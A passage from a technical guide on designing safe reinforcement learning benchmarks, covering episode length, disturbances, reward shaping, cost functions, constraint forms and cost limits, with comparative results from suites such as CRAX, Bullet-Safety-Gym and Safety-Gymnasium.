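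A designer must also decide whether the agent may keep learning in the new environment. Kwon and colleagues did not allow this, but SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), starts with a policy trained under altered dynamics and keeps learning under the true ones. It stayed within its cost limit throughout this second stage on all five tasks, drawn from Safety Gym and two other sources. For many methods, changes in dynamics are harder to handle than new layouts. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that earlier work on safe transfer assumed the dynamics relevant to safety stayed the same.

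### Episode length and early termination

A longer episode tests whether an agent can repeatedly act safely. In the Goal task, the circle moves after each success, so a robot that stops after reaching it once gets less return.

Changing the episode length without changing the cost limit makes the constraint stricter or looser. Every CRAX task has a limit of 25, but episodes last 200 steps in Reach, 1,000 in Goal and 2,000 in Push. An agent can therefore average a cost of 0.125 per step in Reach and only 0.0125 in Push.

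Early termination creates another shortcut, because cost stops accumulating when an episode ends. Suppose a walking robot has an average cost of 0.05 per step and the limit is 25 per episode. Over 1,000 steps its cost is 50, and it fails. If it falls after 400 steps and the episode ends, its cost is 20, and it passes. CRAX's Pathway task counters this by adding a cost for falling. In other tasks where the robot can fall, the lost reward may discourage falling, but the cost constraint does not. Reporting the average episode length and the cost per step alongside the episodic cost would reveal such cases.

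### Disturbances

In a simulator without noise, a policy can travel along the edge of a danger zone without entering it. Disturbances test whether the policy leaves a margin for error and can recover from a push. They are a central feature of *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a suite for comparing reinforcement learning with traditional control methods. The suite simulates a drone and a cart-pole, a cart that moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright.

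A designer can disturb these systems in several places:

- **Starting state.** The cart or drone starts each episode in a random state.
- **Physical properties.** The masses or the length of the pole differ from their usual values.
- **Actions.** The force on the system differs from the one that the policy chose.
- **Observations.** The policy receives inaccurate measurements.
- **External forces.** Wind or a simulated opponent pushes the system.

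Disturbances to actions and observations can be white noise (random variation at every timestep), a step (a sudden change that lasts) or an impulse (a sudden change that soon ends). A configuration file stores the settings, so other researchers can repeat the test.

Yuan and colleagues tested cart-pole controllers with different pole lengths and with noisy actions. The pole-length test is a simple form of transfer, since the policy has to control a system that behaves differently from the one it was trained on. PPO did better on this test when trained with random pole lengths. RAP, an algorithm that trains against a group of simulated opponents, performed well with noisy actions but less well with a changed pole. Robustness to one kind of disturbance is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another. Controllers with a built-in physical model, even an inexact one, appeared to be less affected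 by a changed pole than reinforcement learning without a model. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a thesis on the suite, treats transfer as a separate measure of safety, alongside robustness and constraint satisfaction.

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger set of cart-pole tests. It compares two standard algorithms, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), with two designed for robustness, RAP and its predecessor RARL. All four trained without disturbances and were then tested with white noise, steps, impulses and two kinds of repeating wave, applied to the actions, the observations or the pole itself.

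The policies generally withstood disturbances to their actions better than other kinds of disturbance. PPO kept nearly ideal scores with a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons on the cart, while repeating waves in the observations quickly brought every algorithm's score close to zero. However, forces in newtons and observation errors in metres or radians have no common scale, so the comparison depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose. Within each type of disturbance, where the scale is the same for every algorithm, the two robust algorithms performed about as well as PPO.

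Policies trained without white noise usually did best, even in noisy tests, and training with noisy observations reduced scores to almost nothing. Training with random pole lengths did help in the earlier experiments, so the benefit of varying the training environment depends on what varies.

The scoring could also favor a controller that failed early. Each step earned between 0 and 1, and the final score was the average over the steps before the episode ended. Suppose one controller balances the pole for all 250 steps with an average of 0.6, while another averages 0.8 for 20 steps and then drops it. The second controller gets the higher score. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) reports that SAC benefited in this way under large disturbances. Dividing by the full 250 steps would give the second controller 0.064 and leave the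 first at 0.6.

These tests measured return, not constraint satisfaction. Glossop tried PPO with a safety layer but dropped it because it performed poorly even without disturbances. The layer could handle only one constraint at a time, and the task had two, on the cart's position and the pole's angle. To test constraint satisfaction under disturbances, a designer should measure the episodic cost at each disturbance strength and report the strength at which it first exceeds the limit.

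### Difficulty levels and rankings in CRAX

CRAX has three difficulty levels for each of its eight tasks. In some tasks, higher levels change the environment. In Goal, the mix of hazards changes and the goals shrink, and in Pathway, the gaps between hazards narrow. In other tasks, higher levels change the target constraint. Velocity and Height keep the same arena but lower the permitted speed or height, and in Lift, more feet incur a cost for touching the ground. An average over all level 3 tasks therefore combines both kinds of change.

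The next table shows results for the seven constrained methods. "Safe" is the percentage of the eight tasks in which the average cost was below 25, and a "win" is the highest reward among the safe methods. Besides the algorithms described earlier, the table includes PPO-Cost, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward; PPO-PID, which uses the weight adjustment of Stooke and colleagues; PPO-Sauté, which adds the remaining cost allowance to the policy's input; and CRPO, which switches between raising reward and reducing cost.

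| Algorithm | Level 1: safe | Level 1: wins | Level 2: safe | Level 2: wins | Level 3: safe | Level 3: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Cost | 88% | 0 | 38% | 0 | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 2 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| PPO-PID | 100% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 88% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 38% | 1 | 25% | 0 | 12% | 0 |
| P3O | 62% | 2 | 75% | 3 | 75% | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 1 | 88% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
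| CRPO | 75% | 1 | 62% | 2 | 38% | 0 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but won only two. P3O was safe in 17 and won eight, and FOCOPS was safe in 20 and won six. Which one looks best depends on how much the reader values reward once an algorithm is safe.

Some of these differences are very small. In the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS earned the highest reward, 37.2, but counted as unsafe with a cost of 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian won instead, with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. All five of PPO-PID's failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5, yet they count the same as PPO-Sauté's cost of 480.5 in the easiest Velocity task.

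A higher level does not always mean a lower reward. In Goal, FOCOPS's reward rose from 37.2 on level 1 to 73.3 on level 2, while PPO-Lagrangian's fell from 34.3 to 16.7. Poor results on level 3 do not prove that better safe policies are impossible. Tomilin and colleagues trained some agents on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, dividing the usual number of steps among the levels. This improved level 3 performance in Pathway and Height, and in Reach for every method except PPO-PID, but it did not help in Goal.

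The choice of task family can reverse the ranking of algorithms. FOCOPS did well on two navigation tasks, Goal and Push, and badly on most walking tasks. The results below compare it with PPO-Lagrangian on level 1, with both algorithms within the limit.

| Task | FOCOPS: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push (navigation) | 64.3 | 26.6 |
| Pathway (locomotion) | 876.5 | 8,974.3 |
| Velocity (locomotion) | 228.3 | 2,442.8 |
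| Lift (locomotion) | 0.4 | 15.5 |

FOCOPS would rank first on a benchmark of tasks like Push, but PPO-Lagrangian would on one made up of the other three. All three of Safety Gym's main tasks involve navigation, so a ranking from that suite may not apply to a constraint on speed or foot placement. The order varies even within navigation, since CRPO ranked first on the first two levels of Circle.

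The reason for the reversal is less clear. The navigation tests all used the Point robot, while the locomotion tests used robots with legs, so the robot's body may matter more than the task. Running Goal with Ant, which CRAX supports, would help separate the effects of body and task. Training settings also matter, since changing one of them put PPO-Lagrangian ahead of FOCOPS in Push.

P3O also behaves differently across benchmarks. The *Case Study* in the documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, describes P3O as relatively conservative, with lower costs and lower rewards on four tasks. In CRAX, P3O had the most wins and exceeded the limit in seven combinations, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in one. The OmniSafe runs lasted 10 million steps and the CRAX runs 500 million, so the choice of tasks may explain only part of the difference.

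## Choosing the reward structure

The reward structure determines how much an agent can gain by breaking its constraint. If it can gain nothing, an agent that ignores cost will pass. If almost all the reward lies beyond the cost limit, every agent that passes will have a return near zero, and the benchmark cannot separate good algorithms from bad ones. How often rewards arrive can also favour one algorithm over another.

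### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward arrives only when the agent completes something, such as reaching a goal. A dense reward arrives at almost every step and depends on progress, such as movement towards the goal. Most navigation tasks combine the two. In CRAX's Goal task, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t=\alpha_{\text{dist}}\,(\ell_{t-1}-\ell_t)+\alpha_{\text{goal}}\,n_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the distance to the goal, $n_t$ is the number of goals reached at that step, and the two $\alpha$ terms are fixed weights. Safety Gym lets a designer switch off the dense part, but Ray and colleagues left it on in all their benchmark environments. Bullet-Safety-Gym's Gather task has only sparse rewards, for reaching apples.

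Sparse rewards make an agent more likely to end up safe but useless. An untrained robot in Gather hits both apples and bombs by chance. If it learns to avoid bombs by moving less, it also finds fewer apples to learn from. A dense reward gives the robot a constant reason to move, but it also encourages heading straight for the goal through a danger zone.

Over a whole trip, however, the progress reward doesn't depend on the route. Suppose a goal is 4 metres away behind a danger zone, and $\alpha_{\text{dist}}=1$. The straight route and a 5-metre detour both earn 4 for progress, because the robot ends up 4 metres closer either way. At 0.1 metres per step, the robot can reach 25 such goals in 1,000 steps by the straight route and 20 by the detour. Reward and safety conflict because the detour takes longer. If the episode ended at the first goal, both routes would earn the same return, and only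 discounting would give the agent a reason to enter the zone.

### Shaping terms

A shaping term is an extra reward that guides learning. A badly chosen one can change what the agent learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

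Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. It adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Achiam and colleagues show that this shifts the expected discounted return of every policy by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The costs do not change either, and *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) concludes that the best policy for the constrained problem is still the best one after shaping.

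Benchmarks do not always meet the conditions for this result. CRAX's progress term leaves out $\gamma$, although its algorithms train with $\gamma=0.99$. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that shaping without the discount correction has no such guarantee. Here the omission changes the reward only slightly, by 0.02 per step for a robot 2 metres from its goal when $\alpha_{\text{dist}}=1$.

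The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not the policy that training finds. *RECREG* (2026) uses shaping to redefine a cost function. Potential-based terms made one algorithm collapse to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward, while a different kind of shaping improved both safety and reward for the same algorithm. A benchmark should therefore publish its shaping terms and report a direct measure of success, such as goals reached, alongside the return.

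### Survival bonuses

Walking tasks often add a survival bonus, which the robot earns at every step until it falls. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes a typical reward for tasks with a speed limit. It is a weighted sum of a bonus of 1 for staying upright, the robot's forward velocity, and a penalty for the torque it applies. A fall ends the episode.

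The bonus can make an idle robot look moderately successful. If the bonus and forward speed each have a weight of 1, and we ignore the torque penalty, a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 1,000, and one that walks at 2 metres per second earns 3,000. A constrained agent that keeps a third of the unconstrained return may therefore have stood still the whole time. Reporting the distance travelled would show whether it moved.

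The bonus discourages early falls, but *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* warns that penalties can lead an agent to end the episode as soon as possible. Since a Lagrangian method turns cost into a penalty, it can cancel out the bonus. For example, if the walking robot above incurs a cost of 1 per step and cannot find a way to avoid it, then once the weight on cost passes 3, every further step lowers its score and falling becomes the better choice.

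### Checking that the constraint binds

To find out whether the reward pulls against the constraint, a designer can train an agent on reward alone and divide its cost by the limit:

$$B=\frac{J_c(\pi_r)}{d},$$

where $\pi_r$ is the policy that ignores cost. The constraint binds if $B$ is above 1.

Gronauer ran this check with unconstrained TRPO in all 16 Bullet-Safety-Gym environments. Every constraint was binding, with ratios from 2.47 in BallGather to 38.9 in AntRun. These are the ratios for three of the four tasks:

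| Task | Cost limit | Ball | Car | Drone | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 0.2 | 2.47 | 4.78 | 3.20 | 4.54 |
| Reach | 10 (Ant: 25) | 3.43 | 5.66 | 2.63 | 4.16 |
| Run | 25 | 9.28 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 38.9 |

A larger ratio does not necessarily mean more dangerous behaviour. In Run, episodes last up to 250 steps for Ball, 500 for Car and Drone, and 1,000 for Ant. If episodes run to full length, each robot's cost is 0.92 to 0.97 per step. AntRun's ratio is about four times BallRun's mainly because its episodes are four times as long and the limit is the same. In BallGather, the limit is so low that a ratio of 2.47 means about one bomb every two episodes.

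In CRAX, unconstrained PPO stayed within the cost limit of 25 in two of the eight level 1 environments, Height (cost 20.2) and Pathway (15.0), so the constraint did not bind there. On level 2 it stayed within the limit only in Pathway, and on level 3 it never did. Although PPO ignores cost, it had the highest reward of any safe method in Height on level 1 and in Pathway on level 2, giving it two wins, as many as PPO-Lagrangian.

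Such environments inflate the pass rates of constrained algorithms. PPO-Sauté was safe in three of the eight level 1 environments, but in only one of the six where the constraint was binding (all but Height and Pathway). P3O's pass rate falls from five in eight to three in six. The large gap between FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian in Pathway does not show which algorithm is better at reducing cost, since no method exceeded the limit there at any point in training, according to Tomilin and colleagues.

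The result of the check depends on which agent the designer trains. In the level 1 Height environment, where PPO had stayed within the limit, SAC exceeded it when also trained on reward alone. A designer should therefore try more than one unconstrained algorithm, and train each for as long as the constrained ones, before deciding that a constraint does not bind.

The weight on cost in a Lagrangian method can also show whether the constraint is active. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that at the optimum, a positive weight means the constraint is active, while a weight of zero means the best policy satisfies it anyway. The weight may still be fluctuating when training ends, so its average over the last part of training is more informative than its final value.

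Neither check measures how much reward an agent must give up to be safe. In CRAX's easiest Goal task, PPO's cost was four times the limit, yet PPO-Lagrangian stayed just within the limit and earned 94 per cent of PPO's reward. In a pair of sample episodes, PPO cut through hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

### When the limit leaves almost no reward

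A constraint can also bind so tightly that the algorithms get almost no return. In Bullet-Safety-Gym's CarReach, TRPO's cost was 5.66 times the limit. Three of the four constrained algorithms met the limit, but none of the four achieved more than 4 per cent of TRPO's return. Ranking them by return would mean comparing policies that barely do the task. The binding check does not detect this problem. In CarGather, TRPO's cost was a similar 4.78 times the limit, but the constrained algorithms achieved between 40 and 59 per cent of its return.

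Ji and colleagues found the same problem in Safety-Gymnasium's CarButton1. PPO's cost was 16.09 times the limit, and only two of the eight constrained algorithms stayed within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian kept 1 per cent of PPO's return, and CPPO-PID, which adjusts the weight on cost with a feedback controller, had a negative return. The dense reward allows negative returns. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that in the suite's Goal tasks, a robot that moves far enough away from its goal loses more reward than it earns.

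The cause, as in CRAX's Lift task, may be either an impossible limit or weak algorithms. If no one can produce a policy that does the task within the limit, the designer should loosen the limit or remove some obstacles.

Another option is to make success a requirement. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learned to reach a goal under any one of five constraints. With all five at once, it satisfied the constraints but failed the task. When a further constraint required it to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes, it learned to satisfy all the constraints and do the task. Learning was faster when the weight on this success constraint also multiplied the dense reward, so that repeated failure made the dense reward count for more. A benchmark can apply the same idea without changing any algorithm, by requiring a minimum success rate for a pass.

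### How reward design affected algorithms in Bullet-Safety-Gym

Gronauer's results suggest that the same algorithm can do well with one reward structure and badly with another. The next table covers three of the four constrained algorithms, leaving out CPO. Primal-dual optimisation (PDO) learns a weight on cost, as TRPO-Lagrangian does. Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) takes a step that raises reward and then moves the policy back towards the limit. Gronauer tried nine settings for each algorithm, with four seeds per setting, and reported the highest return among the settings that met the limit. If none did, the table shows the setting with the smallest violation. Each entry gives the algorithm's return as a share of TRPO's, with cost divided by the limit in brackets.

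| Environment | TRPO-Lagrangian | PDO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallGather | 0.75 (1.09) | 0.75 (0.91) | 0.85 (0.98) |
| CarGather | 0.53 (1.35) | 0.59 (0.98) | 0.51 (0.96) |
| DroneGather | 0.63 (0.71) | 0.38 (0.81) | 0.29 (0.85) |
| AntGather | 0.11 (0.82) | 0.08 (0.37) | 0.08 (0.60) |
| BallReach | 0.55 (0.81) | 0.52 (0.83) | 0.11 (0.96) |
| CarReach | 0.02 (0.78) | 0.04 (0.84) | 0.00 (1.14) |
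| DroneReach | 0.21 (0.90) | 0.10 (0.90) | 0.01 (0.84) |
| AntReach | 0.32 (0.94) | 0.32 (0.97) | 0.29 (0.58) |
| BallRun | 0.25 (0.52) | 0.18 (3.58) | 0.09 (0.30) |
| CarRun | 0.23 (0.87) | 0.17 (3.94) | 0.23 (0.91) |
| DroneRun | 0.18 (1.60) | 0.18 (5.72) | 0.29 (1.01) |
| AntRun | 0.63 (0.61) | 0.60 (0.48) | 0.60 (0.98) |

TRPO-Lagrangian was weaker in Gather, where both rewards and costs are sparse. It exceeded the limit with Ball and Car, while PDO and PCPO met it with all four robots. The violations were small in absolute terms. In CarGather, for example, the cost was 1.35 times the limit, which means 0.27 bombs per episode instead of the permitted 0.2. In Reach, which combines dense and sparse rewards, TRPO-Lagrangian and PDO met every limit.

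PDO had the most trouble in Run, which gives a dense reward for running between two boundaries and adds cost for speeding or crossing a boundary. It exceeded the cost limit with three of the four robots, by factors of 3.6 to 5.7. Gronauer notes that policies in Run overshoot the limit within a few updates, so an algorithm has to reduce cost sharply early in training.

Noise is one likely explanation for the Gather result. Each update in CarGather uses 32,000 steps, or 64 full-length episodes. An agent exactly at the cost limit would touch about 13 bombs in those episodes, so chance alone could easily shift the measured cost by a quarter of the limit.

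The way each algorithm updates its weight on cost could also explain both results. TRPO-Lagrangian used stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weight in proportion to the excess cost. At a learning rate of 0.1, TRPO's excess of about 460 in CarRun would raise the weight by about 46 in one update, while its excess of 0.76 in CarGather would raise it by 0.076. PDO used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, so the weight changes by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of the excess. TRPO-Lagrangian's weight would then rise quickly in Run and slowly in Gather, while PDO's would rise at a similar pace in both, which may be too slow for Run.

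Some of the evidence does not fit this second explanation. If PDO's weight had been too small, both its return and its cost in Run should have been high, but its return was only 17 or 18 per cent of TRPO's in the three failures. Its policies may have slowed down a lot but stayed just above the speed limit. Gronauer also found that Adam reduced PDO's violations overall.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of sparse rewards, because Gather and Run also have different costs and limits. A cleaner test would run the same Safety Gym environment with and without its dense reward.

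### Penalties inside the reward

Including a safety penalty in the reward function makes results harder to interpret, because the penalty also affects agents trained on reward alone. In the first section's example, the detour policy (return 22, cost 24) scored highest with a penalty between about 0.22 and 0.55 per unit of cost. If the reward contains a penalty in that range, an agent trained on reward alone chooses the detour, and the constraint no longer binds. If the hidden penalty is larger, even a perfect constrained algorithm chooses the timid policy. A Lagrangian method cannot correct this, because it adds its own weight on cost to the hidden one, and that weight cannot be negative.

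Some reward penalties overlap with the safety constraint even though they don't explicitly refer to safety. A penalty on torque, for example, may discourage a robot from running fast and so partly enforce a speed limit. In CRAX's Pathway task, a fall counts against the robot twice because it ends the survival bonus and adds to the cost. A designer can detect such overlaps by repeating the binding check without the penalty.

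A fixed penalty is still useful as a separate baseline, because it shows whether a constrained algorithm does better than ordinary reinforcement learning with a cost term. CRAX's version, PPO-Cost, uses a weight of 1 everywhere. On level 1, that weight was too small for Push, where the cost was 150.8. In Velocity, it kept the cost at 1.0, far below the limit, and got slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, whose cost was 12.0. PPO-Cost's results therefore apply only to a weight of 1.

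A report on such a baseline should state the penalty weight, how the researchers chose it, which other values they tried, and whether they tuned it separately for each task. It should give the cost and the original return separately, so that the detour policy's return is reported as 22 whatever the penalty. *MC-CPO* (2026), on automated tutoring, provides most of this information for its baseline. It gives the two penalty weights, 0.5 and 1.0, says they came from a small pilot search, and lists five other values between 0.05 and 5 from its larger experiments, where the choice made no difference. It also says the baseline does not guarantee that the constraints hold.

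The number of training runs used to search for penalty weights also matters, because a single good result can hide a long search. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tried seven penalty weights for each unwanted behaviour in a navigation task. With two behaviours to discourage, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met the requirements and did the task well, but with three, none of the 343 did.

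## Choosing the target constraint

To turn an instruction such as "keep out of the danger zones" into a target constraint, a designer must decide what counts as a cost, how much cost to allow, and whether the limit applies to the average episode, the worst episodes or every step. Changing any of these choices can turn a pass into a failure, even if the policy's behavior stays the same.

### The cost function

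The simplest cost function is an indicator, which is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Safety Gym uses indicators by default. So do the speed-limit tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where Ji and colleagues set the cost to 1 whenever the robot moves faster than a threshold. A graded cost also depends on how serious the event is. Tomilin and colleagues use both kinds in CRAX. Leaving out constant weights, the two versions compare as follows:

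| Unsafe event | Indicator cost | Graded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Being inside a round hazard of radius $\rho$, at distance $\ell$ from its centre | $1$ | $1-\ell/\rho$ in Goal and Push; $(1-\ell/\rho)^2$ for a foot in Pathway |
| Moving at speed $v$, above a threshold $\tau$ | $1$ | $v-\tau$ |

An indicator cost measures how long an unsafe event lasts but not how bad it is. A robot that brushes against a pillar for ten steps has a cost of 10, while one that crashes into it at full speed and bounces off within a step has a cost of 1. Grading the cost by depth inside a danger zone does not solve this, because a robot that crosses the zone twice as fast spends half as many steps inside, so its cost halves under either version. If impact speed makes a collision dangerous, the cost function has to include it.

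The choice between an indicator cost and a graded cost can also change which policy satisfies the constraint. Suppose the speed threshold is 2.62 metres per second and episodes last 1,000 steps. One policy exceeds the threshold by 2 metres per second for 20 steps, and another exceeds it by 0.01 metres per second for the whole episode. Their indicator costs are 20 and 1,000, but their graded costs are 40 and 10. With a limit of 25, the first policy passes only under the indicator cost and the second only under the graded cost.

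A new cost function changes what the limit means, even when the verdict stays the same. If a robot's positions are spread evenly over a round hazard, its average cost per step inside is 1 with an indicator, 1/3 with the linear grading and 1/6 with the squared grading. A limit of 25 then allows 25, 75 or 150 steps inside the hazard. Level 3 of CRAX's Goal task mixes the two kinds of cost by adding square hazards with an indicator cost to the round, graded ones. A step just inside the edge of a square hazard therefore incurs the same cost as a step in the middle.

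Papers can describe the same cost function differently. *SGPC* (2026) and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) describe the hazard cost in Safety-Gymnasium's Goal tasks as an indicator, while *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes it as proportional to how far the robot has entered the hazard. Anyone comparing results across such papers should check the code and settings behind them.

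Indicators remain popular partly because they are easy to interpret, since a cost of 25 means 25 unsafe steps. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), who learn cost functions from an evaluator's feedback in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, add that people find it easier to label behaviour safe or unsafe than to score it. But an indicator stays at 0 until the robot crosses the threshold, so it gives the learning algorithm no warning. *V-OCBF* (2025), a method for learning safety filters from recorded data, instead uses the margin $\tau-v$, which shrinks as the robot approaches the speed limit.

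### One total or several costs

Many environments contain more than one kind of danger. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind at every step, along with a combined cost. The combined cost can be the sum or an indicator that is 1 if anything unsafe happened and 0 otherwise. A robot that hits a vase while inside a danger zone has a combined cost of 2 with the sum and 1 with the indicator. Ray and colleagues used the indicator, with one limit covering all the dangers.

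A single total lets the agent choose which rule to break. With a limit of 25, it can spend the whole allowance on hitting moving objects if that earns the most reward. Giving collisions a larger weight makes them more expensive, but the agent can still trade them against time in danger zones. Separate limits rule out the trade:

$$J_{c_1}(\pi)\le d_1,\qquad J_{c_2}(\pi)\le d_2.$$

A designer might allow 20 steps in danger zones and 5 steps of contact with moving objects. Separate limits make learning harder, since a Lagrangian method then has to adjust a weight for each constraint. In the experiment described earlier with five constraints, the agent met all five but failed the task until reaching the goal became a constraint too.

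Summing costs can also make a task stricter under the same limit. In CRAX's Lift task, the cost at each step is proportional to the number of restricted feet on the floor. Level 1 restricts two feet and level 3 restricts four, so the maximum cost per step doubles while the limit stays at 25.

### The form of the requirement

Write $C=\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t$ for the episodic cost. Most benchmarks limit its average, but Wachi and colleagues review seven forms of constraint, and Ray and colleagues mention another, based on conditional value at risk (CVaR). The main options are:

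- **Expected total cost:** $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$. The average episode must stay within the limit.
- **Chance constraint:** $\Pr(C>d)\le\delta$. At most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes may exceed the limit.
- **Conditional value at risk:** $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$. The average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes must stay within the limit. The formula is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\{z+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(0,C-z)]\}$.
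- **Expected cost per step:** $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le d_t$ for every $t$. Each step has its own limit, averaged over episodes.
- **Almost-sure total cost:** $\Pr(C\le d)=1$. Every episode must stay within the limit, apart from events of probability zero.
- **Almost-sure cost per step:** $\Pr(c_t\le d_t)=1$ for every $t$. Every step of every episode must stay within its limit.

Suppose $d=25$, episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost is an indicator. Policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy B also averages 20, but its cost is 0 in 90 per cent of episodes and 200 in the rest.

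| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 20: pass | 20: pass |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 0%: pass | 10%: fail |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes at most 25 | 20: pass | 200: fail |
| Every episode at most 25 | Pass | Fail |
| No unsafe step in any episode | Fail | Fail |

The table omits the expected cost per step because it depends on when the unsafe steps occur. If policy A's 20 unsafe steps fall at random in the episode, each step has a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the policy meets a limit of 0.025 per step. If they are always the first 20 steps, the policy breaks that limit at each of them. Meeting a limit of 0.025 at each of 1,000 steps guarantees an average total of at most 25, but the reverse is not true.

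A policy can meet a chance constraint and still fail the constraint on average cost. A policy with a cost of 0 in 96 per cent of episodes and 1,000 in the rest meets the 5 per cent requirement, because a chance constraint doesn't restrict how far the bad episodes exceed the limit, but its average cost of 40 is too high. A CVaR constraint restricts both the average cost and how often episodes exceed the limit. If the worst tenth of episodes average at most 25, then so do all episodes together, and at most a tenth of them can exceed 25. However, whether a policy passes depends heavily on $\alpha$. Policy B's CVaR is $20/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ of at least 10 per cent, so it passes if the CVaR is taken over at least the worst 80 per cent of episodes.

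Some researchers use an average to enforce a chance constraint, because averages are easier to optimise. This works because, as Wachi and colleagues state, the probability of at least one unsafe step is no larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. An average of at most 0.05 unsafe steps therefore guarantees that at most 5 per cent of episodes contain one. This limit can be much stricter than necessary. A policy with ten unsafe steps in 1 per cent of episodes and none in the rest averages 0.1 and fails, although 99 per cent of its episodes are safe. Similarly, to guarantee from the average alone that at most 5 per cent of episodes exceed 25, a designer would have to limit the average to 1.25.

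An almost-sure limit on the total works like a budget. If costs cannot be negative, the total stays within $d$ exactly when the cost of each step is no more than what remains:

$$c_t\le d-\sum_{k<t}c_k\quad\text{for every }t.$$

A robot that has taken 24 unsafe steps under a limit of 25 can take only one more. Its policy must account for how many remain, since the same position may call for different actions with 20 left than with none. PPO-Sauté therefore includes the remaining allowance in the policy's input.

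Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a total budget still allows individual violations. They require the agent to stay in a safe region at every step, from every possible starting state. An average over episodes also averages over starting states, so good results in easy layouts can offset bad ones in hard layouts. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint as holding from every state, but judge a policy by its average cost over 128 test episodes.

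Wachi and colleagues also discuss limits on the variance of the return, which are useful in finance. Ray and colleagues reject such limits as safety requirements because they mix safety with task performance. A robot that drives through the same danger zone in every episode can have a return with zero variance.

### Matching the form to the purpose

Wachi and colleagues advise choosing the form of constraint according to the level of safety the application needs. Almost-sure constraints usually give more safety and less reward than average ones. An average constraint suits costs such as wear on a joint, where a good episode offsets a bad one, but not collisions with people.

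The designer also has to specify whether the constraint applies during training or only to the final policy. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for limits on total cost usually aim to meet the limit by the end of training, while those for almost-sure limits on each step usually try to guarantee safety during training as well. A benchmark that evaluates only the final policy doesn't measure whether the second group succeeds at staying safe during training.

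A common form of constraint is also more practical, because most algorithms in the main open-source libraries address either the expected total or the almost-sure total. A benchmark with a CVaR constraint would have fewer ready-made baselines. A designer can still run algorithms built for averages on it, but a failure then shows only that they do not meet a requirement they were not trained for. Running an algorithm built for the almost-sure total on a benchmark that limits the average is less of a problem. A policy that keeps every episode within 25 also keeps the average within 25, though it may earn less reward than the average limit would have allowed.

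### Where limits come from

Safety Gym lets the designer choose the limit. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their own experiments, which allows the robot to be unsafe for 2.5 per cent of a 1,000-step episode. Later researchers often kept the number but applied it to something else. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 25 for robots that break a speed limit, in environments with different episode lengths. CRAX uses 25 for time in danger zones, depth of entry, excess height and forbidden foot contact. Nothing about these events makes 25 of each equally acceptable, so the shared number is not a common standard.

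Speed-limit tasks need a speed above which a step counts as unsafe and a maximum number of unsafe steps. Safety-Gymnasium sets the speed limit at half the top speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reaches with the same body. Descriptions of this rule differ in how long PPO trains. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) gives 10 million steps, and *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) gives 1 million. An agent trained for longer may run faster, which would make the speed limit looser.

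CRAX's level 1 thresholds match the Safety-Gymnasium ones, and its higher levels scale them down. These are the thresholds in metres per second:

| Body | Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX level 1 | CRAX level 2 | CRAX level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2.62 | 1.97 | 1.31 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.21 | 2.41 | 1.60 |
| Walker2d | 2.34 | 1.76 | 1.17 |
| Hopper | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

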